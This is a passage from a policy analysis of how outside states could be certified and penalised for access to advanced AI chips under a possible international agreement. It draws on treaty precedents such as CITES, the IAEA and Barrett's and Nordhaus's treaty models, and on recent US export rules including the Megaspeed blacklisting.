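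The new government then found that traders held 56 tonnes of ivory under valid import licenses from the previous government. Nobody doubted that the ivory had an illegal origin, but the secretariat concluded that the government could not confiscate it, because the imports had been legal in Burundi. Chips that a company imported lawfully using its government's false certificate could be just as hard to recover.

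### A meeting of the parties

Under the ozone treaty, the parties decided together at their annual meeting whether an outside state complied, using figures that the state had sent and a committee had reviewed. Deciding jointly makes it harder for one government to grant approval as a favor. But the parties normally decide by consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort, so a few determined states can hold up an application. In an AI agreement that included both the United States and China, each might block applications from states friendly to the other.

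An annual meeting is also slow. If the capacity of the largest AI data center keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than triple while an applicant waits a year for a decision.

CITES had this problem with ivory in Burundi, which joined the treaty in 1988. Traders there held 56 tonnes, and the new government had confiscated about 28 tonnes. In March 1989 the Standing Committee, a smaller group that acts between conferences, allowed the government to sell the confiscated ivory and spend the proceeds on conservation. By the time the tender went out in June, the United States and the European Community had decided to ban ivory imports, and nobody bid. The committee left the decision on the traders' ivory to the full conference in October.

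The conference banned commercial trade in African elephant ivory but did not settle Burundi's case. Fifteen years later, the secretariat was still setting out options in CITES's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi* (2004), and the traders had taken the government to court. Some of the ivory probably left the stockpile eventually. Scientists tested eleven tusks from a seizure in Uganda that included tusks with inventory markings. They found that nine came from elephants killed between 1985 and 1988, which fits the age of Burundi's stock.

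Djibouti had a smaller problem in March 1989, when it asked about re-exporting 301 tusks that it had failed to register on time. The secretariat answered within ten days that only the conference, which was six months away, could make an exception. Parties to an AI agreement could avoid such waits by giving a standing committee the power to decide between meetings, including on cases nobody had foreseen.

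### International inspectors

The NPT makes inspection a condition of nuclear supply. Article III.2 forbids parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make or process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. The rule also applies to buyers outside the treaty, and the IAEA's statute allows it to inspect these states at their request.

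The buyer declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then measure and sample the material, compare the results with the records, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, before anyone could make one. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, and the target for detecting the loss of ready-to-use plutonium is about a month.

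An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of chips by the same reasoning. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

If inspectors came every 90 days, they would have to notice the loss of about 32,000 H100s to catch such a run before it finished. With monthly visits, the figure would be about 96,000. The parties could therefore make visits less thorough if they made them more frequent, though better algorithms would lower both figures every year.

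At the IAEA, inspectors report what they find, and the 35-state Board of Governors decides by majority vote whether a state has broken its obligations. The board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

A formal finding of noncompliance can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not formally find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005. A state can also obstruct inspectors without expelling them. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, which its safeguards agreement allowed.

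For outside states, the scope of inspections has mattered more than their speed. Suppliers long read Article III.2 of the NPT as requiring safeguards only on what they sold. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, ran a Canadian-built reactor in Karachi under IAEA safeguards while it enriched uranium for weapons at Kahuta, which the agency had no right to inspect. Inspectors could correctly report that none of the reactor's fuel was missing while the weapons work continued. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, although it later made an exception for India.

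The same mistake would be easy to make with chips, since an outside state could train a forbidden model on chips it had made itself or smuggled in. The certificate would have to cover all the state's large data centers, whoever had supplied their chips.

### Private auditors

Governments often let private companies check compliance. Under a 1993 European directive, the maker of a high-risk medical device could not sell it until a "notified body" had examined the maker's quality controls. The notified body was usually a private firm approved by a national government. It saw the maker's documents, visited its factory and could refuse approval, but the maker chose the firm and paid its fees.

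TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, approved the quality controls of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010.

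The court held that the directive did not generally oblige TÜV to do any of these things unless it had signs of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced audits at least once every five years, but that minimum would still be low for a data center that could move its chips in a weekend.

Auditors remain attractive because there are many of them and a buyer can hire one quickly. To address the conflict of interest, an agreement could have an international body choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on chip sales. The auditor's contract should require surprise visits and access to purchase records. Otherwise an auditor could do everything its contract required and still miss fraud, as TÜV did.

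### The supplier's government

The supplier's government has evidence that no other certifier has, including license applications, shipping records and intelligence reports. It also already has a process for making decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security handled about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Who can block an approval depends on the program. Any of the four departments on the End-User Review Committee can refuse a data center, whereas the Commerce Secretary decides on new entries to the list of approved Emirati companies after consulting only two other officials.

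BIS has few people to check what happens abroad. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to Congress, BIS head Kessler (2026) said that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases than they could handle. The enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, and he asked for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. The number overseas had already grown from June 2025, when BIS had 12 export control officers abroad (Axios, 2025).

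In the fiscal year to September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers to see whether they are genuine and are using the goods as promised. It made only 54 of them before shipment, about one for every 565 license applications. Most decisions to approve a sale therefore relied on paperwork and intelligence.

The officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 of them all year, each did about 135 and had less than two working days per check for planning, travel, the visit and the report. That may be enough to confirm that a machine tool is in its factory, but an officer could not go through a large data center and its customer records in that time.

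Suppose, with invented numbers, that BIS had approved 200 data centers abroad and wanted two officers to spend a week at each one twice a year. This would take 800 officer-weeks a year, the full-time work of about 18 of its 25 people. With 65 officials, the same program would use a little over a quarter of them. The budget request would make serious inspection of chip buyers possible, but only if BIS assigned a large share of the new staff to it.

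Money alone may not be enough. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2025 that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. BIS is seeking 1,077 positions for 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The existing checks also vary in quality. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how the bureau looked for goods reaching Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The bureau had made 676 checks.

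| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer was complying | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavorable | There were signs of a violation | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | 14% |

An unverified check often meant that the buyer would not cooperate or the officer could not find the goods. A certifier of AI chips would have to treat such a result as a failure, because a buyer with something to hide would much prefer an unverified result to being caught.

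The auditors were more critical of how BIS chose what to check. Its specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One reviewed the past 12 months of transactions, and another the past five years. Most specialists did not say whether they used the bureau's guidelines for choosing high-risk shipments, and one was not familiar with them. Officers did not always pass their evidence to supervisors, and BIS did not always follow up on bad results.

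BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. Its current leadership took over after the period reviewed and cites a rise in penalties from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Larger penalties should deter some exporters, but someone has to notice a violation before it can be penalized.

GAO raised a different problem about firearms exports. Staff of the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, do some of the checks for BIS. The two agencies had no guidance on keeping these conflicting duties separate. The same official might help an American company win a foreign customer and later judge whether that customer was honest.

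### The promise to MGX

A government may also have interests in a buyer that are unrelated to security. The July 2026 rule for the UAE provides for favorable review of license applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment company. This provision is one sentence in the Federal Register text, which gives no reason for favoring MGX and does not state what the company must do in return.

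MGX had earlier invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family, issues it. A stablecoin's issuer typically invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

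Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty, and that Trump's financial disclosure showed a gain of $263 million related to that deal. She asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler to explain the decision to Congress. *How Trump's $500 Million UAE Crypto Deal Trades U.S. National Security* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes a similar case based on the timing. The stake changed hands days before Trump's second inauguration, and the administration agreed to supply the chips months later.

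The Commerce Department cited the UAE's defense partnership and its help against Iran. Those reasons could explain the country's upgrade, but not why BIS singled out one investment company. On the Trump family's crypto business in general, the White House said in 2025 that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there was no conflict of interest.

ChinaTechNews notes that nothing in the rule shows that the dealings with World Liberty influenced it. The order of events doesn't prove it either, because Washington had military and commercial reasons to favor the UAE, and the same rule gave eight American companies license-free access.

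But there is no way to settle the question, because BIS promised a favorable review before seeing the applications and published no standard, and license applications are normally confidential. Even if the decision was proper, another government could conclude that an investment in the president's family business helps its companies get chips. An international committee could require members with a financial tie to an applicant to stand aside, but when one government is the only certifier and the tie involves its head, nobody else can take over the decision.

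### Certifying a state or a company

US programs for data centers mainly certify companies, while the treaties on ozone, chemicals, wildlife and nuclear material all deal with states.

Some of the necessary promises can come only from a government. A company cannot prosecute smugglers, guarantee that the army won't seize its chips, or give inspectors a legal right to enter its competitors' buildings.

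However, a certificate for a whole state covers all its data centers alike. If one of twenty broke the rules, the certifier would have to overlook the breach or punish nineteen operators that had done nothing wrong. It would probably overlook the smaller breaches. A state certificate is also weak evidence that any particular building is secure.

Certifying companies avoids both problems but creates others. A company can change owners, so its certificate has to lapse when control passes to someone the certifier has not examined. Companies also far outnumber states, and each has a reason to seek special treatment, as the promise to MGX illustrates.

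The distinction between a company and its state matters less where both have the same leaders. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs both G42 and MGX, is also the UAE's national security adviser. A certifier that trusted G42 but not the Emirati government would be relying on him, as the company's chair, to resist demands he could make as national security adviser.

The IAEA signs a safeguards agreement with the state and then adds a "facility attachment" for each site, which specifies what the inspectors may measure there and how often. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring the state to pass laws, admit inspectors and declare all its large data centers before any company there could apply. Each data center would then need its own approval. A data center would lose its approval after a security lapse, while a government that hid a data center or shut out the inspectors would lose the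 certificate for the whole country.

This would also help Taiwan. Inspectors need access and a legal basis for it, but they can work in Taiwan without settling who is sovereign there, as the IAEA's inspectors already do.

### Which certifiers to combine

| Certifier | Main evidence | Speed | Who can block approval | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing state | Its own statement and laws | Immediate | The exporting state | Burundi licensed the trade it had promised to control |
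| Meeting of the parties | Data from the applicant, reviewed by a committee | Up to a year or more | A few determined parties | CITES left Burundi's ivory in limbo for at least fifteen years |
| International inspectors | Measurements, records and site visits | Regular visits, but years for a contested finding | A majority of the governing board | Safeguards on one reactor left Pakistan's weapons program alone |
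| Private auditors | Company documents and visits | Probably weeks or months | The auditor, unless the buyer finds another | TÜV missed a fraud for a decade |
| Supplier's government | Applications, shipping records and intelligence | About two months for an average license | One or more of its departments | Few checks before approval, and favors it need not explain |

The evidence supports dividing the job among different bodies. The outside state would first submit a written declaration, because inspectors need something to check and a false statement gives the parties clear grounds to act. International inspectors would then test the declaration and publish a finding. They could hire private auditors for routine counts, as long as the inspectors rather than the buyer chose the auditors.

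A standing committee of the parties would then decide by a two-thirds majority within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, and publish its reasons. Members with a financial interest in the applicant would not vote. The supplier's government would still license each shipment. It could refuse a certified buyer if its intelligence services knew something the inspectors did not, but it could not approve a sale to a buyer the committee had rejected. That limit would end its power to grant favors, such as the promise to MGX.

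There are good reasons to doubt that governments would accept this. It would take away a freedom that the United States has just used to reward an ally, and a supplier that dominates the market has little need to share the decision. Supplier governments might also refuse to show their intelligence to a committee that included their rivals, so its members would vote without the most important evidence.

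Several stages of approval also discourage honest buyers. If an applicant that deserves approval has an 80% chance of passing each of three stages, it has only about a 51% chance of passing all three. Some buyers would turn to a supplier that asked fewer questions, if one existed.

The most serious objection to an AI inspectorate is the time it would take to set up. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its board did not approve the model agreement for inspecting all of a state's nuclear material until 1971. An AI inspectorate could learn from that experience, but it would still have to recruit experts whom AI companies pay very well, and it could not yet verify a cap on training. For the first few years, supplier governments would probably have to do most of the certifying themselves. Without a new institution, they could already publish the standard and the reasons for each approval, and bar officials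 with a financial interest from taking part.

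## What can a supplier do when an approved buyer breaks the terms?

An AI chip keeps working after its maker stops selling to the owner. Nvidia says it builds no kill switches into its chips, so a supplier that discovers a breach can punish the buyer and withhold the next shipment, but can't disable the chips it has already delivered.

### What a cut-off does to chips already delivered

Suppose a supplier cuts off an outside buyer that owns 100,000 H100s, a seventh of the capacity of the largest known data center in July 2026. If the largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow each year by a factor of

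2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3.

The buyer's own stock will hardly change. At the American supercomputing center's replacement rate, it would lose only about 450 chips a year.

The buyer's training methods can still improve without new chips. The last column below is for a hypothetical forbidden model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train at the time of the cut-off. It is calculated with the buyer's chips running at 40% of peak speed and the computing needed for training falling by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

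| Time since the cut-off | Largest data center (H100-equivalents) | Buyer's capacity as a share of it | Time the buyer needs to train the forbidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 14% | 289 days |
| 1 year | 2.3 million | 4.4% | 96 days |
| 2 years | 7.5 million | 1.3% | 32 days |
| 3 years | 25 million | 0.4% | 11 days |

A cut-off works against a buyer that wants to keep up with the leading developers (third column). It does little against one that wants a particular dangerous ability and can wait for it (fourth column), which should alarm the supplier.

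The figures for the third year are the least reliable. A data center of 25 million H100-equivalents would have more capacity than the whole world had in January 2026, so growth may well slow before then. If the doubling time were a year instead of seven months, the buyer would still have 1.8% of the leader's capacity after three years. The figures in the last column also depend on the buyer being able to learn the new methods, which would be harder if the parties to an agreement restricted publication.

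An AI agreement could weaken the cut-off further, because it is meant to slow the parties down. If the parties stopped expanding their data centers, the buyer in the example would keep its one-seventh indefinitely.

### From halted deliveries to expiring licenses

Halting deliveries is the mildest remedy, and also the easiest because the supplier needs nobody's cooperation. The more chips a buyer is still expecting, the more this hurts it. Humain so far has permission for only a small part of the chips it plans to buy, so it would lose a great deal, much more than a buyer with a finished data center.

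A supplier can keep more leverage by delivering in batches. If it sent 100,000 chips in ten equal shipments, inspected the site before each one, and caught the buyer breaking the terms after the third, the buyer would have only 30,000 chips. Batches would also slow down honest buyers, who would leave some of their buildings and contracted power unused while they waited.

The supplier can also stop providing software updates, spare parts and engineers' help. The chips would still run on the software already installed. Over time, the owner would lack security fixes and tools for newer kinds of models, and would have to find replacements for failed network equipment and power supplies elsewhere. This would make a large data center more expensive to run, but a government that badly wanted to use it could probably keep it running.

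Loss of status goes further because it can bind every supplier subject to one government's export controls. If a company is on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, any supplier needs a license to sell it the goods, software and technology that the listing covers, so the company can't simply replace Nvidia with AMD.

The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the US controls, allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction and prison sentences of up to 20 years. The fine alone may not deter a smuggler. If someone can resell chips for 50% more than they cost, a fine of twice the purchase price outweighs the profit only when the chance of having to pay it is above one in four. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom US police can arrest or another government will hand over. Both penalties pose little threat to a foreign government ministry that misuses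 its chips.

None of these remedies stops a delivered chip, but a license built into the hardware could. The chip would do a fixed amount of work and then stop until its owner loaded a new license, which only the supplier could sign. The length of the license would limit how much computing a buyer could do after being caught breaking the terms. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s need about 29 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a buyer with a fresh 30-day license would have just enough time to finish one. With a 7-day license, it would complete about a quarter of the run.

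Chips sold today have no mechanism that lets a supplier shut them down remotely, and a buyer could try to tamper with chips that had one. Buyers would also worry that a hacker, or a supplier in an unrelated dispute, might shut down their hospitals' computers.

The strongest practical remedy today is to have a company from the supplier's state operate the chips. If an outside customer breaks the terms, the operator can close the customer's account the same day, without waiting for a court or a new kind of chip. This protects the supplier as long as the host government does not take over the data center, but it leaves the outside state without chips of its own.

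### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is the clearest example of how slow the existing remedies are. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest chip customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

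US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that the Singapore investigation covered possible false declarations in server purchases, and that BIS checked goods, documents and end use at Megaspeed in June 2025. A former executive later received a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning, because she had knowingly given the police inaccurate information.

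In October 2026 Megaspeed was still building a large data center in Malaysia, pictured in Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026). On November 23, BIS moved to put the company and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. They now need a license for everything US export rules cover, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

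BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. This low standard is sensible for a decision about future sales, but BIS took 17 months after its visit to apply it. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, the capacity of the largest data center would have grown more than fivefold in that time.

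Pausing deliveries over a suspicion that proves false sets the buyer back by some months. That is a much smaller harm than sending more chips to a buyer that is breaking the terms, because the supplier may never get those chips back. An AI agreement could therefore let the certifier suspend deliveries as soon as it opens a serious investigation, perhaps for 90 days at a time, but require stronger evidence before permanently revoking the buyer's status.

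A blacklist of named companies also has an obvious gap, because a listed company's owners can set up another one. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but that November it suspended the rule for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. The rule would have covered Megaspeed's unlisted affiliates, but it was not in force when BIS listed the company.

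### The rule of November 2026

A week before it listed Megaspeed, BIS announced a much broader response, a rule that took effect three days later, on November 19, 2026. The rule has two main parts.

The first requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these five countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, none of the seven companies blacklisted in November is in Indonesia or Brazil, so the blacklist does not explain why those two countries are among the five.

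Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license if the seller reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Google can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a license, whereas a Malaysian telephone company has to apply for one, even if its data center is more secure. The exemption makes sense for enforcement, since Washington can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, but it is a rather crude test of whether a particular data center will keep its chips safe.

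The second part applies to data centers anywhere that give companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed state, including China, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 760 H100s or 86 Rubins, roughly a thousandth of the capacity of the largest data center. Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer would pass the threshold partway through its second rack. BIS will review license applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese customers outright. American-owned data centers need this license too.

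The second part also legally applies to chips that have already arrived, even if, as Morrison Foerster notes, their owner was not party to the original sale. But the stated consequence for an existing data center that misses the 90-day deadline is that it will "face future export restrictions". Although a government can change the rules for delivered chips at any time, its easiest sanction is to withhold future shipments.

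BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may blacklist the companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions would affect even firms that have never bought an AI chip, so a government that depends on the American market would take them seriously. But the rule's summary does not define toleration, and US officials could have trouble telling a state with few inspectors from one that protects smugglers.

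### Support and criticism

The rule has support in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closed loopholes China had exploited for years. He has a point about remote access, which controls on shipments alone had left open.

Critics also object to how Washington made the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government put the rule into effect without the usual public consultation and is collecting comments until January 19, 2027.

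The timing suggests political motives too. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, the Commerce Department was trying to look tough after news stories that it had ignored smuggling, and Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over personal conduct that included a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. These circumstances don't make the rule wrong, but if rules respond to scandals and summits rather than a published standard, buyers will struggle to predict the next one.

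Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely. A data center operator that relied on BIS's earlier view of remote computing might now be accused of having broken the law all along, which goes further than closing the loophole for the future.

### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

The day after the announcement, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could help American officials check companies in Singapore. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use the country to get around them. The same day, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued trusted access, as Tham reports.

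Wong also argued that the sales figures exaggerate the problem. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because Nvidia's customers have them sent elsewhere. This arrangement can explain the gap without any wrongdoing, but it also makes diverted chips harder to trace. Wong expected Singapore to cope with losing some transshipment business and worried more about the chips that local companies use.

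Malaysia has more at stake in new construction. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government told data centers to follow the American rule and said it would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated the requirements. The government also began reviewing chip shipments for illegal re-exports.

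Two weeks later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rule because it did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked Washington to "give us a list", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

A flaw in the American approach is that Washington threatens states that tolerate evasion, while Nvidia and BIS hold the records a host government needs to detect it. Under an AI agreement, the supplier could give the host government each buyer's name, the number of chips and their serial numbers when it approves a shipment. A corrupt official might warn the smugglers, but the supplier could reduce that risk by withholding the names of companies under investigation.

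Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim wants Malaysia to keep both its American and Chinese suppliers. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and producing chips for their own markets. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he describes the American condition as a requirement that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. The November rule's license requirement concerns chips entering Malaysia, so he may have been describing another part of the trade talks.

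### When the supplier changes the terms

Anwar's position is a sensible precaution for a state whose supplier keeps changing its rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips Singapore could buy, but Washington dropped it in May 2025 and promised a replacement. Singapore joined Pax Silica that December. Eleven months later, a data center operator in Singapore with no American parent needed a license for every shipment of advanced chips. The requirement came with three days' notice and a conditional 30-day allowance for some goods already in transit.

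Nobody has shown that this operator broke any terms, so the November rule differs from a remedy for breach. It ended license-free access for all non-American buyers in five countries because of what a few companies may have done. Such a response is quick, and it makes it harder for a smuggler to reopen under a new name. But it also reduces the reward for good behavior, because careful companies lost access along with careless ones.

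Buyers can respond by looking for other suppliers. If, to use an invented figure, there is a 10% chance each year that Washington will tighten the terms for a given country, the chance of five undisturbed years is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

A company that needs five years to recover the cost of a data center might accept slower chips from Huawei if their supply looked safer. So far Singapore and Malaysia have mainly asked Washington for clearer terms, as one would expect while American chips are much better. The risk that buyers will switch grows as competitors catch up, and the original supplier can no longer pressure a buyer that has switched by withholding chips.

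The weakness of current remedies reassures buyers, because a data center in Singapore can keep using the chips it already has whatever BIS decides next month. Hardware licenses that expire would give the supplier an effective way to respond to a breach, but they would also put the buyer's whole investment at risk whenever policy changed. Buyers would therefore need more protection against the misuse of stronger remedies.

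An AI agreement could provide that protection by setting a remedy for each kind of breach in advance. If an inventory report was late, the supplier might pause the next shipment until it arrived. If more than, say, 1% of a site's chips were missing without explanation, the operator could lose its status but keep the support it needed to run the rest safely. The chips would be shut down only if the committee that certified the buyer found that it had trained a forbidden model or shut out the inspectors. The supplier could not make that finding alone.

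The agreement would also have to specify what happens if nobody decides on a license renewal in time. If hardware licenses lapsed during a delay like the one that held up H200 sales to China, a data center that had followed the terms would shut down because of unfinished paperwork. Licenses could instead renew automatically unless the committee voted to stop them, but a buyer with allies on the committee could then delay the vote and keep its chips running.

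## When does access without membership remove the reason to join?

Published terms, limited grounds for a cut-off and a committee to guard against sudden policy changes would make conditional access more dependable for outside buyers, and also a better substitute for membership. Economists who study environmental treaties have mostly analyzed a simpler problem, in which a state either joins or faces a penalty for staying out.

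### Barrett on trade bans and tipping points

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that no world authority can make a state join a treaty. He argues that a treaty has to attract enough states, make them comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially. Negotiators can easily achieve one or two of these by giving up the rest. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Canada and Japan won generous credit for carbon absorbed by their land and forests, which kept them in the treaty but weakened it. An AI agreement could likewise attract nearly every state if it placed no limits on what they could train.

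A trade ban can help with all three requirements. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty has a minimum participation clause, which keeps it from taking effect until enough states have joined. When this works, every state joins and the members never have to restrict trade.

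The clause matters because a ban does little harm to outside states when only a few states impose it, but a lot when most do. Once membership passes a tipping point, every remaining state does better by joining.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested this on groups of five German students. In one version of the game, which linked trade to contributions to a public good, a player earned these points per round:

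| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player contributes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| The player does not contribute | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

If two others contribute, a player earns more by holding out (15 against 12). If three others do, contributing pays better (17 against 14).

The groups voted on whether to play this linked game or to keep trade independent of contributions. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to link trade to contributions, and everyone could still choose whether to contribute. Nineteen of the 20 groups tried the link, and 15 of those coordinated very well. Under the other rule, the link took effect only if three of the five members voted for it, and those three had to contribute for the next five rounds. Nineteen groups tried this version too, and almost all succeeded.

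The voting rule made more difference when trade was worth less and the tipping point was four. Under those conditions, all 20 groups tried the link when one vote was enough, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. When four votes were needed, three-quarters of the groups tried the link and succeeded.

The players were students with a few euros at stake, not governments. Still, the result suggests that chip-producing states should, as a precaution, make their ban take effect only when enough of them have joined for it to hurt its targets. Because few states matter in chip production, the tipping point may depend more on which of them join than on how many.

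The threat to cut off outside states also has to be credible, but trade sanctions usually also hurt the states that impose them. Barrett (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the ozone treaty's trade ban was credible mainly because the parties feared leakage, the movement of production to non-parties. Parties to an AI agreement would have a similar reason to carry out the threat, but they would lose chip sales.

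Barrett also writes that the ozone parties never had to impose their restrictions. This is slightly overstated, because in 1993 they told several non-parties that the ban applied to them. A ban also does not always work. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modeled two groups of countries that differed in their demand for fuel and in how much climate change would harm them. Depending on those differences, an embargo on free riders could stabilize the agreement, or it could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

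### Nordhaus on climate clubs

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed a similar solution for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He defines a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of producing something that benefits them all. A club works if each member gains more than it pays in dues, members can exclude or penalize outsiders cheaply, and no member wants to leave. Members of his climate club would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

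Nordhaus finds that climate agreements without a penalty stay small or weak. In a simple version of his model, ten identical countries form five stable pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient level. Larger groups fall apart because each new member raises the carbon price the group should set, which makes leaving more tempting.

Nordhaus uses the United States as an example. If every other high-income country joined at a carbon price of $25 per ton and there was no tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. The difference is the $15.6 billion the tariff would cost it as an outsider plus the $36.7 billion in trade benefits it would earn as a member.

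Members of Nordhaus's climate club would penalize nonmembers with tariffs, and a country can gain from a modest tariff on its imports. A company that refuses to sell chips just loses the sale. Chip suppliers would therefore have to care more about the purpose of their agreement than club members would.

His full model covers 15 regions and 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. With a $25 target carbon price, low tariffs raised the world average to the target. With a $100 target, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and at medium tariff rates the average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. Similarly, a very strict cap on training in an AI agreement might restrain less training in total than a moderate one if it led most states to stay out.

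Nordhaus made the penalty all or nothing because he wanted governments to focus on two choices, in or out. He considered tariffs based on the carbon content of each product, which many other scholars had favored, and found that they did little to make countries join. Conditional access to chips adds a third choice, which is to stay outside the agreement and still get chips by meeting certain conditions.

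Barrett and Dannenberg object that Nordhaus assumes outsiders will not retaliate, an assumption they do not find credible. In their model, retaliation raises the tipping point and can remove the reason to join altogether. For instance, a large outside state that lost access to chips might stop exporting minerals that chipmakers need.

### A model with three choices

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It describes one outside state's choice, using five values:

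- *a* is the value of the chips to the state.
- *b* is the value of benefits that only members get.
- *c* is the cost of treaty duties.
- *s* is the cost of the access terms.
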